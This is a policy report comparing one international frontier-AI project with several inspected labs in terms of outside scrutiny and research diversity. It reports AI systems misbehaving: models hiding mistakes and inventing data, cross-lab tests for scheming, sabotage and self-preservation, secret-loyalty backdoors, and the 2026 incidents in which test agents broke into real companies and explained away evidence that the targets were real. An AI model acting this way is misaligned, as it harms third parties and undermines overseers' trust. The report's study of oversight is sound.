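# Outside scrutiny and diversity of alignment research: one international AI project or many inspected labs

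## The two arrangements and what outsiders need from them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. For-profit companies make most of it. The best models of one year are ordinary the next, so the set of frontier models keeps changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best across a wide range of capability tests. It uses capability rather than spending or computing power because capability bears more directly on risk. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Much of that checking requires access to the frontier models themselves, so it matters to outsiders who owns them.

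Proposals for governing frontier AI differ on who should build it. Under a single international project, only one organisation, owned by several states, would have the right to build it. Under the alternative, inspected labs, several separate developers would do the work, each open by law or agreement to outside inspection. Both arrangements are meant to make AI safer, and people argue for each on many grounds, such as theft of models, racing between companies and the concentration of power. This report covers only which arrangement would allow more outside scrutiny, and whether a single project would narrow alignment research to one institution's agenda. Outside scrutiny means the examination of a developer by people it does not employ or command, who can report what they find.

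"International AI project" can mean several things. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines an international project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.) That definition doesn't require a monopoly, although the design the note recommends has member states ban frontier training elsewhere. A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, often means a shared institute that studies safety while companies go on building the strongest models. From here on, "single international project" always means one with a monopoly.

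As of December 2026, neither arrangement exists. UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November by asking member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN has two new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They assess evidence and build agreement between countries, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, but they have no right to enter a lab. The two leading AI powers disagree about going further. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose oversight within the UN.

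The closest thing to inspection in the United States is a voluntary national arrangement. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

### The atomic precedent

The choice between one joint project and many inspected ones is eighty years old. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to study the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer was its physicist, and the other three came from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Their findings appeared in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues,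 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

Like most people at the time, the consultants first considered a treaty outlawing atomic weapons, with international inspectors to catch cheats. They studied the idea in some detail and unanimously abandoned it. The first difficulty was that making nuclear fuel for power and making material for bombs are the same process for much of the way, so an inspector at a lawful plant has to judge what its owner intends to do with the product.

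They thought the inspecting agency could judge that well only if it knew the operations as thoroughly as the operators did. It would also have to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it. An agency that only inspects cannot manage this for long, because in a young field the relevant knowledge comes from doing the work. Its staff would be looking for factories that ran on principles they had never heard of, while the people who had discovered those principles would have strong reason to keep them secret.

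Inspectors would also be hard to recruit. The job required scientists, and Barnard and colleagues wrote that policing and auditing offered them "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". One estimate was that a single diffusion plant, which separates the fissile part of uranium from the rest, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. They would also see industrial secrets, and the consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

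This argument about competence was only part of the consultants' case. They said that their reasons were mainly political and organisational, and that the heart of the difficulty was national rivalry in a technology so easily turned to weapons. They still considered inspection a "vital" component of any system, but they rejected it as the only safeguard over an industry that nations otherwise ran as they liked.

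Their remedy was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the reactors and separation plants that could supply material for a bomb. Only the Authority would conduct research on atomic explosives. All safer work would stay in national and private hands under licence. For example, a university could run a small research reactor on "denatured" fuel leased from the Authority, treated so that it would not readily make an explosive.

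Two features of the design matter for AI. First, the Authority's inspectors would be its own working scientists. They would visit licensed laboratories as research colleagues and engineering advisers, and would notice what was going on because they understood it. Barnard and colleagues thought this would be far more effective than any direct attempt to inspect. Second, the design changes what counts as a violation, which makes violations much easier to spot. Once only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a warning, whatever its owner says it is for, and inspectors don't have to decide whether a permitted mine is being misused.

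The plan was never tried. The Soviet Union vetoed a later version, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations. The 1946 argument that builders make better inspectors therefore has no evidence from a working Authority to support it.

### What the argument implies for AI

This argument is a problem for inspected labs, because people who have never trained a frontier model may not know what to ask those who have, and the answers go out of date quickly. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, raised much the same worry about a CERN for AI that did not build the strongest systems. Such a body would depend on companies for information, would learn of discoveries late, and might struggle to attract researchers for that reason. The essay added that moving safety researchers into a separate institute could take them further from the labs where the risks arise.

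The Authority would have been very well placed to watch everybody else, but someone would also have had to watch the Authority. Barnard and colleagues wanted the nations of the world "thoroughly informed at all times" about its operations, and they proposed an overseeing organ, perhaps the Security Council, that would work roughly as congressional appropriations and investigating committees do in Washington. By their own reasoning, though, a committee that builds nothing would be slow to recognise a new danger inside the organisation it oversees. And if only one organisation may do the dangerous work, there is no second group of experienced builders who could become informed critics. Barnard and colleagues partly saw this too, and warned that it would be unwise to exclude experts outside the Authority from knowing about the dangerous activities or taking part in them.

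So the 1946 case supports having a single project inspect others. But outsiders trying to inspect the single project would face the same problem that the consultants found with inspection generally, and they would have one fewer possible solution.

The analogy is also loose because the inspectors of 1946 had to find a hidden diversion of material by a hostile state, while an outside alignment researcher usually wants to know whether an openly acknowledged model behaves as its developer claims. If the developer cooperates, outsiders can make up for much of the experience they lack by reading the records and questioning the staff. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers (people paid to attack a system to find weaknesses), none of whom need to run a rival business. They suggest that an auditing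 body that lacks some skill could subcontract or form a consortium.

The old argument still mostly holds if the developer does not cooperate. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lower levels rely on what the company tells them. Only auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Lilienthal's group reached a similar conclusion, that inspectors can do useful work on a developer that wants to be understood but nobody yet knows how to give strong assurance about an uncooperative one.

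### Five kinds of outsider

A professor with a research grant and an auditor with a court order need quite different things, but five needs recur among outsiders. They need access to the relevant models, records or people, and the competence to interpret them. They need independence from the developer, which can otherwise punish an unwelcome finding. They also need the right to publish, and someone who hears the finding must be able to act on it. The table applies these needs to five kinds of outsider.

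| Outsider | Access | Competence | Independence | Right to publish | Someone able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher, at a university or non-profit | A current model to experiment on, with a view of its internals where the question requires it | Research skill, and enough computing power to test a result at realistic scale | Funding and a career that do not hang on the developer's goodwill | Freedom to report bad results without a lawsuit or loss of access | Researchers who can repeat the work; a developer or regulator willing to respond |
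| Hired or embedded evaluator | Unreleased models, training records and staff | Knowledge close to that of the developer's own staff | Pay and renewal that do not depend on the findings | Narrow limits on what the developer may cut from a report | The developer's board, or a regulator that receives the uncut version |
| Statutory auditor, whom a law requires and empowers | A legal power to demand documents and interviews | Enough expertise to notice an incomplete answer | Appointment and fees outside the developer's control | A duty to state conclusions, even where details stay secret | A regulator or court that can fine, order changes or halt work |
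| Whistleblower | Already has it, through the job, though often only to one corner of the work | Usually has it | Protection against dismissal, lawsuits and loss of pay or shares | A lawful route around confidentiality agreements | An authority with jurisdiction over the developer |
| Rival developer | The other firm's products and papers, and any model it agrees to share | Already has it, from building comparable models | Free of the developer's control, but with a stake in its failure | Free to publish, though silence may pay better | Customers, regulators, or the developer itself |

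An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's, but belongs to an independent body. Whistleblowers are harder to classify as outsiders because they are insiders until they speak out. They are included here because their information reaches people the developer does not control, and because some facts, such as pressure on a safety team to sign off early, may be visible only to insiders.

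Meeting one of these needs does not make up for failing another. An evaluator with excellent access but no right to publish can advise the developer, which may be useful but gives the public no evidence. A researcher who can publish anything but has seen only the released product will have little of consequence to report. The number of audits, or of outside researchers with accounts, is therefore a poor measure of scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who grant deeper access today mostly do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developers keep substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some secrecy is legitimate, since an account of how a safeguard works can help somebody break it. They propose that the public version of a report omit such details while the board, the executives and in some cases a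 regulator receive the full version.

The choice between the two arrangements affects some rows of the table more than others. A single project removes rival developers, at least at the frontier, so outsiders can no longer compare one frontier developer's safety practices with another's. Statutory auditors depend on a statute, so auditing a body owned by several states requires first settling whose law applies. The last column shows a similar difficulty for whistleblowers. For independent researchers, who the owner is may matter less than the terms on which it grants access.

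### Pluralism, and what only looks like it

Research pluralism means that groups pursue different approaches, choosing their questions and judging results independently. The definition doesn't depend on the number of researchers. Pluralism affects which work gets done, whereas scrutiny catches errors in existing work.

Suppose a project employs twenty alignment teams in ten countries. One scientific board sets the programme, all twenty teams work on improving the same method for supervising models, and the board decides which results are good enough to build on. This may be an excellent way to improve that method, but the project is still pursuing only one approach. If the method has a flaw that the board cannot see, a team that suspects it has to persuade the board before it can spend time investigating. Under pluralism, the team could investigate without the board's approval, risking only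 its own resources if it was wrong.

Having several labs does not guarantee pluralism. If companies copy one another's methods, hire from the same few research groups and chase the same test scores, their separate ownership adds less pluralism than it seems to. A single project, meanwhile, could fund groups it does not direct and agree in advance not to overrule them. We can use the definition of pluralism to decide what to look for, but whether institutions behave in these ways is an empirical question.

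Barnard and colleagues wanted to keep research diverse, and urged the Authority to give "vigorous encouragement" to work in national and private hands. This was feasible because dangerous atomic research can be separated fairly well from the rest. Medical tracers and small reactors pose little danger, so the Authority could leave them to anyone with a licence. It would have kept research on explosives for itself. Alignment research is harder to separate in this way. Some of it can be done on small or old models, but the questions people worry about most concern the behaviour of the strongest models, which a monopoly would hold. The closest counterpart to leasing out denatured fuel is structured access, which lets outsiders study a model through controlled tools or rooms without handing over its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run or alter it. How much independent research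 could be done this way depends on who sets the terms of access.

### A rule for comparing the two

Forethought says that whether an international project is desirable depends on "what the realistic alternatives are", and counts regulated private development as one of them. This is sound advice but hard to follow consistently. People usually go wrong by comparing their preferred arrangement as designed with the other as officials and companies would really run it.

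To some extent, the 1946 report compares an inspectorate with its probable faults against an Authority whose faults were mostly still undiscovered. In discussing inspection, it describes governments obstructing, bribing and threatening inspectors, and says such incidents "could not be avoided". In discussing the Authority's relations with the UN and its member states, it says none of the matters "appears to present insuperable difficulties". The report admits that much about the Authority remained to be worked out, and it may have been right about which scheme was better. Someone who favours inspected labs could make the reverse mistake by assuming the highest level of audit, which does not exist, backed by law, and comparing it with a slow and secretive treaty organisation.

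A fair comparison sets an ideal single project against ideal inspection of private labs, and a likely version of one against a likely version of the other. The ideal versions should assume equal political will. Governments willing to hand frontier AI to a common body would presumably also be willing to give inspectors real powers over private labs, so a strong treaty should not count as an advantage of the single project alone. The likely versions should be equally pessimistic. For inspected labs, that means something like the December agreement, under which companies hire their own auditors. For the single project, it means that the strongest member makes most of the decisions, an arrangement Forethought proposes largely because it considers it feasible.

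The evidence for the two arrangements is uneven, and the rule cannot fix that. Existing labs have a record that includes contracts, published audits and public quarrels. A single project exists only as designs, which don't show whether it would fire people or redact documents. The best available substitute is the conduct of existing treaty organisations and large scientific collaborations, though how closely each resembles an AI project is a matter of judgement.

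## The case that a single international project would be easier to scrutinise

Frontier companies keep much from outsiders because they want to hide it from each other. Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, had earlier argued for merging the companies' efforts into one project, partly because of their secrecy. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* points out that companies with similar capabilities hide things to protect a competitive advantage as well as for security. A project with no competitors would have no such advantage to protect. It could admit that a model cheats on its tests without losing customers to a firm that had kept quiet about the same problem. The weights would still have to stay secret, but Brundage thinks secrecy about the rest of the project would mostly do harm, partly because fewer people could criticise its security.

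Another reason to expect scrutiny is that governments don't trust each other. In his note for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill expects countries that join a project to demand checks and balances, because each will fear that the others could use it to disempower them. Member states would have different interests, and some could afford their own experts. A company's investors broadly want the same thing from it, and they may not question it closely while the share price rises.

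A merger would also simplify access for outside researchers, who now have to bargain with each company separately. Brundage expects that one project would mean a clear set of models that everyone wanted to study, and much more joint investment in the practical work of letting people study them safely.

Finally, a single project would give evaluators more time. A three-month evaluation is of little use if competition forces a release after three weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single project could set one standard for when to pause and wouldn't need such an exception.

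I think the argument about commercial secrecy is the strongest of these, but it depends on who joins.

A project that excluded a major AI power would still have a rival to keep secrets from, and China is not a founding member in MacAskill's design. A single set of access rules would also need to be generous to help outsiders, because a researcher the project turned away would have no other frontier developer to ask.

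### Three designs

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest design, a secure facility created by treaty with the sole right to train models above a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation). They argue that auditing comes too late, because auditors examine a finished system and a model may become dangerous during training. They therefore want constant oversight and the means to abort a run. MAGIC would begin with models no stronger than existing ones and move up slowly once it could show that these were safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

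*Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that includes MAGIC, adds an argument about the burden of proof. Under the companies' voluntary policies, development continues until auditors find evidence of danger. MAGIC would need positive evidence of safety before it built anything more powerful. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't depend on a monopoly, since *Taking control* also proposes that national regulators enforce it on companies that train fairly large models below MAGIC's threshold.

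Governments would oversee MAGIC, and almost nobody else would see inside it. Hausenloy and colleagues would divide the scientists into compartments, monitor their lifestyles, and have them sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. The project would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. Non-compete clauses would keep scientists from working on similar AI projects after they left. That makes sense as a way to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, but broad clauses would also silence the people best qualified to criticise MAGIC from outside. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralisation could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten labs with independent scientific direction as a variant. They also say a separate auditing body could complement MAGIC, but don't design one.

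Brundage's "CERN for AI" is much more open. A growing coalition of companies and countries would first build secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then pool their resources to build more capable models. The coalition would become the leading developer over time, but not necessarily a legal monopoly, so it only partly fits the definition of a single international project used here. Outside scientists would study the internals of the strongest models on site or through special interfaces. Companies in the coalition would test one another's models for weaknesses, and the public would have a say in how much risk was acceptable. Brundage also wants strong whistleblowing processes, so that staff can quickly disprove false claims by the leadership.

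He acknowledges that outside scientists could have some of this access today, without a merger. He sees a conflict between openness and keeping ahead of rogue projects. He would try dividing the project's technical secrets among groups of staff, to limit what any one leaker could reveal. But he worries that too much division would make it impossible to earn outsiders' trust, and in that case he would rely on the project's lead in computing power instead.

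MacAskill's design, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the treaty organisation that set up the global communications satellite system in the 1960s. The project would fund very large training runs and contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Companies and other countries could buy in, but companies would get no votes.

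Votes would be allocated by ownership share. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that had agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and the remaining 23% would go on sale in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which company to hire, would need two-thirds of the vote.

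How much this two-thirds rule restrains the United States depends on how the project counts votes. If every share counts, the nine founders together have 67%, which is barely enough, so almost any founder could block a decision that no country outside the nine supported. If unsold shares and shares owned by companies don't count, at most 77% of the shares would vote at the outset. The United States' 52% is more than two-thirds of that, so it could make even major decisions alone. The main text of MacAskill's note prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but his draft treaty omits that condition.

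The design also has physical safeguards against a takeover by the United States. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six founders to agree. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing as one way to do this. That method splits a secret so that a chosen number of parts can restore it, while any smaller number reveals nothing.

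MacAskill presents all this as work in progress. In a footnote, he writes that he has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

### What the draft treaty gives outsiders

The plain-English draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix has no clause on outside researchers, published audits or whistleblowers. It defines a safe model as one that has been extensively tested, without specifying who tests it. An expert committee may decide whether AGI has arrived, but has no other task. The only clause on oversight covers members that want to train their own large models. They would need the project's approval and would have to let it verify that their models could not meaningfully automate AI research, but nobody would have a matching right to inspect the project.

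The project would follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules linking a model's capabilities to the precautions its developer must take. Members would adopt the policy by a two-thirds vote and could include outside audits in it, but the treaty doesn't require them to. Countries in good standing could buy access to whichever models the project chose to offer. Researchers in those countries could presumably study those models as customers, without access to unreleased models or training records.

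Even the members have no explicit right to information, though they receive profits, votes and permission to buy advanced chips. Members of the original Intelsat, by contrast, had free access to all inventions, technical data and information, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). If distrust among governments is supposed to make the project easier to scrutinise, members seem to need at least a right like this.

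It would be unfair to read too much into these omissions, because the draft is short, MacAskill expects many of its details to be wrong, and nothing in it forbids outside scrutiny. But the draft does show that its checks mainly protect governments from one another. A kill switch lets a member stop the project but gives no information about how a model behaves. A government that learned something alarming might publish it or keep quiet in return for a concession.

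Access for outsiders is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so a simple majority of votes would decide it, and the United States holds that majority. Adding access to the list could make it harder to get, because approval would then require two-thirds of the votes. A better clause would grant access by default and require a two-thirds vote to refuse it.

Contracting out the work might make the project somewhat easier for outsiders to scrutinise. National courts generally cannot hear cases against a treaty body or compel it to give evidence, a rule known as the immunity of international organisations. But a private contractor would normally still be subject to its own country's laws, including any rules on safety reports or whistleblowers, unless the treaty exempted it.

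### A national design with a legislature above it

Hastings-Woodhouse gives much more attention to oversight, though in a different case, where the US government takes control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should, but draws on interviews with experts to propose safety features for such a project.

The most important safeguard would be a civilian-led board of technical experts. An act of Congress would give it binding authority over the training and internal use of larger models. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site. At set checkpoints, such as before training a new model or using it internally, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

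One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Department of Energy must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants her proposed board to have the final say on technical safety, though not on strategy or diplomacy.

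Below the board, she proposes an internal audit team to check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. It would have no part in managing the risk, so that it had less reason to bias its estimates. Staff would also have a protected channel for dissent.

Existing watchdogs would also scrutinise the project. Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, can demand records, issue subpoenas and receive disclosures from whistleblowers. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it. That office reports its findings to Congress twice a year, and the public must get them within 60 days, except anything that would threaten national security. The Government Accountability Office, which audits how agencies spend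 public money, could also examine the project, as it did the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either has enough technical expertise, so she suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

An international project could copy much of this. A treaty can set up an expert board, require safety cases and keep risk assessment separate from risk management. The limit on members from one party could become a limit on members from one country. These features would make a project more careful, but most are internal. The board might read every safety case without publishing anything.

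The parts that come closest to outside scrutiny are the hardest to copy, because they rely on Congress. The project's managers can't abolish a board that exists by statute, or ignore a subpoena that a court will enforce. A treaty body has no parliament above it and answers to the same member governments that run it. Each country's parliament could question its ministers and withhold its contribution, and Congress would have a lot of influence because the United States would be the largest investor. But none of them could order the organisation to hand over its files.

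A treaty could make up for some of this by giving auditors a right of entry and a fixed date for publishing their reports. Someone other than the project's governors would have to appoint the auditors. The governors might still amend the treaty, so these clauses would need more protection than MacAskill's two-thirds rule provides, especially if the United States could meet that threshold alone.

### Whether the checks would last

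Formal protections may not be enough. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists several checks that a merged project could have, including transparency about its capabilities and risk analyses, and limits on political lobbying. But it then asks what would make the project keep to them after it had become very powerful. Competing companies have to keep offering good products to survive, whereas a monopoly's checks are only a matter of policy and so are easier to drop.

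Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how a project might become too powerful for its overseers to control. If AGI speeds up AI research enough, the first project to build it could quickly reach superintelligence and gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. By default, the project's governing board would control how the superintelligent systems behave. From then on, other institutions could constrain the project only if it let them. Inspected labs have a real advantage here. The note concedes that a private company is the least likely developer to end up in this position, because its government starts with far more power, can monitor it, and can step in.

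The note responds that corporate governance is even less suited to this kind of power. A chief executive with AGI might ignore the board and shareholders, or the government might seize the company in a hurry, creating a national project that nobody had designed. This is a fair point about where private development could lead, but it doesn't show that an international project would keep its promises.

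The best reply is to give several governments control that doesn't depend on promises, and the kill switches and divided weights are attempts to do that. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a simple model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any one leader would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would all have to cooperate, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

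This calculation assumes that each leader becomes authoritarian independently of the others. In a comment on the note, a reader warned about failures that affect several countries at once. If one leader's turn to authoritarianism raised the chance that each of the other three would follow to 50%, the combined risk would be 2.5%, about 16 times as high. The calculation should also count only the leaders whose consent is necessary. For decisions that need only a simple majority, that number is one, because the United States has 52% of the votes.

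Physical control could still help outsiders indirectly. Four founders could refuse to unlock the weights until the project admitted independent auditors, and the other five would be too few to unlock them alone. The threat would work best before the project started running the model, since running it requires an assembled copy of the weights.

The other part of the reply is a time limit, for which Intelsat is a precedent. When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had about 60% of the votes, and an American company managed the system. The initial agreement was temporary, and the United States kept its promise to negotiate a permanent one. The new terms took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and moved management to Intelsat itself, with a transition lasting until 1979.

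But the United States had expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it was giving up control that would probably have become harder to defend anyway. Forethought notes that the country may be less willing to make such a trade if its lead in AI is growing, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive advantage. MacAskill's draft treaty makes this problem worse, because it allows the permanent terms to wait until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the project might no longer need anyone's consent. If the interim agreement expired before the project trained its most powerful models, the other members would still have bargaining power.

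## The case that several inspected labs would be easier to scrutinise

With several labs, each can be scrutinised by people who have built the same thing elsewhere. A treaty can give outsiders the right to enter a monopoly, but it can't supply such people. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, December 2024, updated March 2025). They say that merging western AI development into one project would leave fewer people with both the skill to recognise malpractice and a reason to expose it. This partly answers the 1946 objection that inspectors fall behind because they don't do the work themselves, since rival labs' engineers do that work.

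Hadshar and Davidson's most worrying example is a secret loyalty, where someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve everyone. They think this would probably be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent people would know how to find it.

Competition may also reveal information that nobody has demanded. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to give labs a reason to examine one another's systems, and to publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. Labs do publish a lot. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, for example, carries research results alongside tools such as Petri, an open-source program in which AI agents set up test situations for other models. It is hard to know how much of this comes from a wish to look good. Researchers inside a single project would presumably want to publish too, though their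 managers might not let them.

Competing labs have to keep selling their models, and this constrains them more firmly than policy constrains a monopoly. It also helps outsiders directly, because anyone who can buy a model can test it. A single project could keep its most advanced systems for itself.

Commercial pressure does less to keep incident reports and training records public, because a company can stop publishing them without losing customers. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes or making up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*). Because this is only a policy, OpenAI could drop it.

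Hadshar and Davidson call their note rough and say it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. They can't tell whether competition to be safer would outweigh the temptation to cut corners, and they think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They were also considering a western project closely tied to the US government. A project with many member states would at least add governments with a motive to look for malpractice, though they might not have the skill to find it.

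### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results together on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, through a public interface and compared the results with those of four of its own. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

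The Claude models were good at putting a developer's standing instructions ahead of a user's conflicting requests, and slightly better at it than o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They were easier to persuade to act against their safety training than o3 or the smaller o4-mini. On questions that tend to provoke invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided some errors but made them less useful. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people to achieve some aim. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, while Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't.

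Anthropic put OpenAI's models in simulated situations that might prompt sabotage, self-preservation, flattery or help with misuse. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the skill to find weaknesses in each other's models, and they published what they found. OpenAI also learned from some of Anthropic's tests that covered areas outside its usual priorities, such as whistleblowing by models.

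OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that human testers had designed to trip up its own models, so they could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude. The automatic grading also made mistakes, and in one scenario Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for them.

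The bigger limitation for scrutiny is that the exercise covered only public models. It could not show whether either company had trained a model carelessly or was using a dangerous one internally. A well-funded researcher could have run similar tests as an ordinary customer, though without the relaxed safeguards. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and could describe several of the weaknesses as much improved. OpenAI wrote that labs must "hold each other accountable", but the exercise needed both companies' consent, and a lab with something serious to hide could decline to take part.

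### The disclosures of summer 2026

A year later, four leading developers acknowledged that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. These incidents are a better test of the argument, because the companies had something embarrassing to hide.

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was the first to report publicly that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. OpenAI wrote that its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its side by the time the two companies' teams made contact.

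Fuller accounts in August were less flattering to OpenAI. The company learned that its agents had breached Hugging Face only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also seen warning signs weeks before the breach.

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July in response to OpenAI's announcement, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, and it published them on 30 July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

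All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, a security company that several labs use. Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations during its tests. On 5 August Meta announced that its model had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing, and that Irregular linked the case to the problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

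Google was the last to disclose publicly. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Irregular informed Google in late July, and Google made no public disclosure at the time. It did make sure that the three affected companies knew. Google publicly confirmed what had happened only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

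In this sequence, no frontier lab exposed another. The discoveries came from a victim, from labs or their contractor reviewing past tests, and from a government institute, and Google's case came out only after a newspaper reported it. Anthropic's review is the only step that a company has attributed to a rival's disclosure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's examples may have influenced Meta, but so may the notice from Irregular.

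Google's silence of about seven weeks is the clearest evidence against the idea that competition rewards openness. By early August three rivals had admitted similar incidents, so Google could have done the same without standing out. It evidently expected to gain little by disclosing and to lose little by waiting.

Still, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its old tests, and Anthropic then told two organisations about intrusions they had missed. It also urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. A well-run single project would probably also have searched its old tests after a first incident, but it might have been less willing to publish what it found, since no competitor would have made it look secretive by comparison.

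Having several accounts also helped outsiders judge each one. Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the breach when OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its announcement, a contrast Forlini (2026) drew in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face could write its report because it had its own records and experts. It would probably still exist under a single project, unless the treaty banned far more than frontier training, so a monopoly would not remove this check.

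The labs also interpreted their incidents differently. Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic likewise described its own cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them partly to two alignment problems. Its models had been too ready to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Google may have had better grounds for its view, since it says that Gemini stopped once it recognised the targets as real, whereas one of Anthropic's older models carried on. But outsiders can now ask Google why it did not classify its incident as misalignment. With a single developer, they would have had no second interpretation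 to compare with the first.

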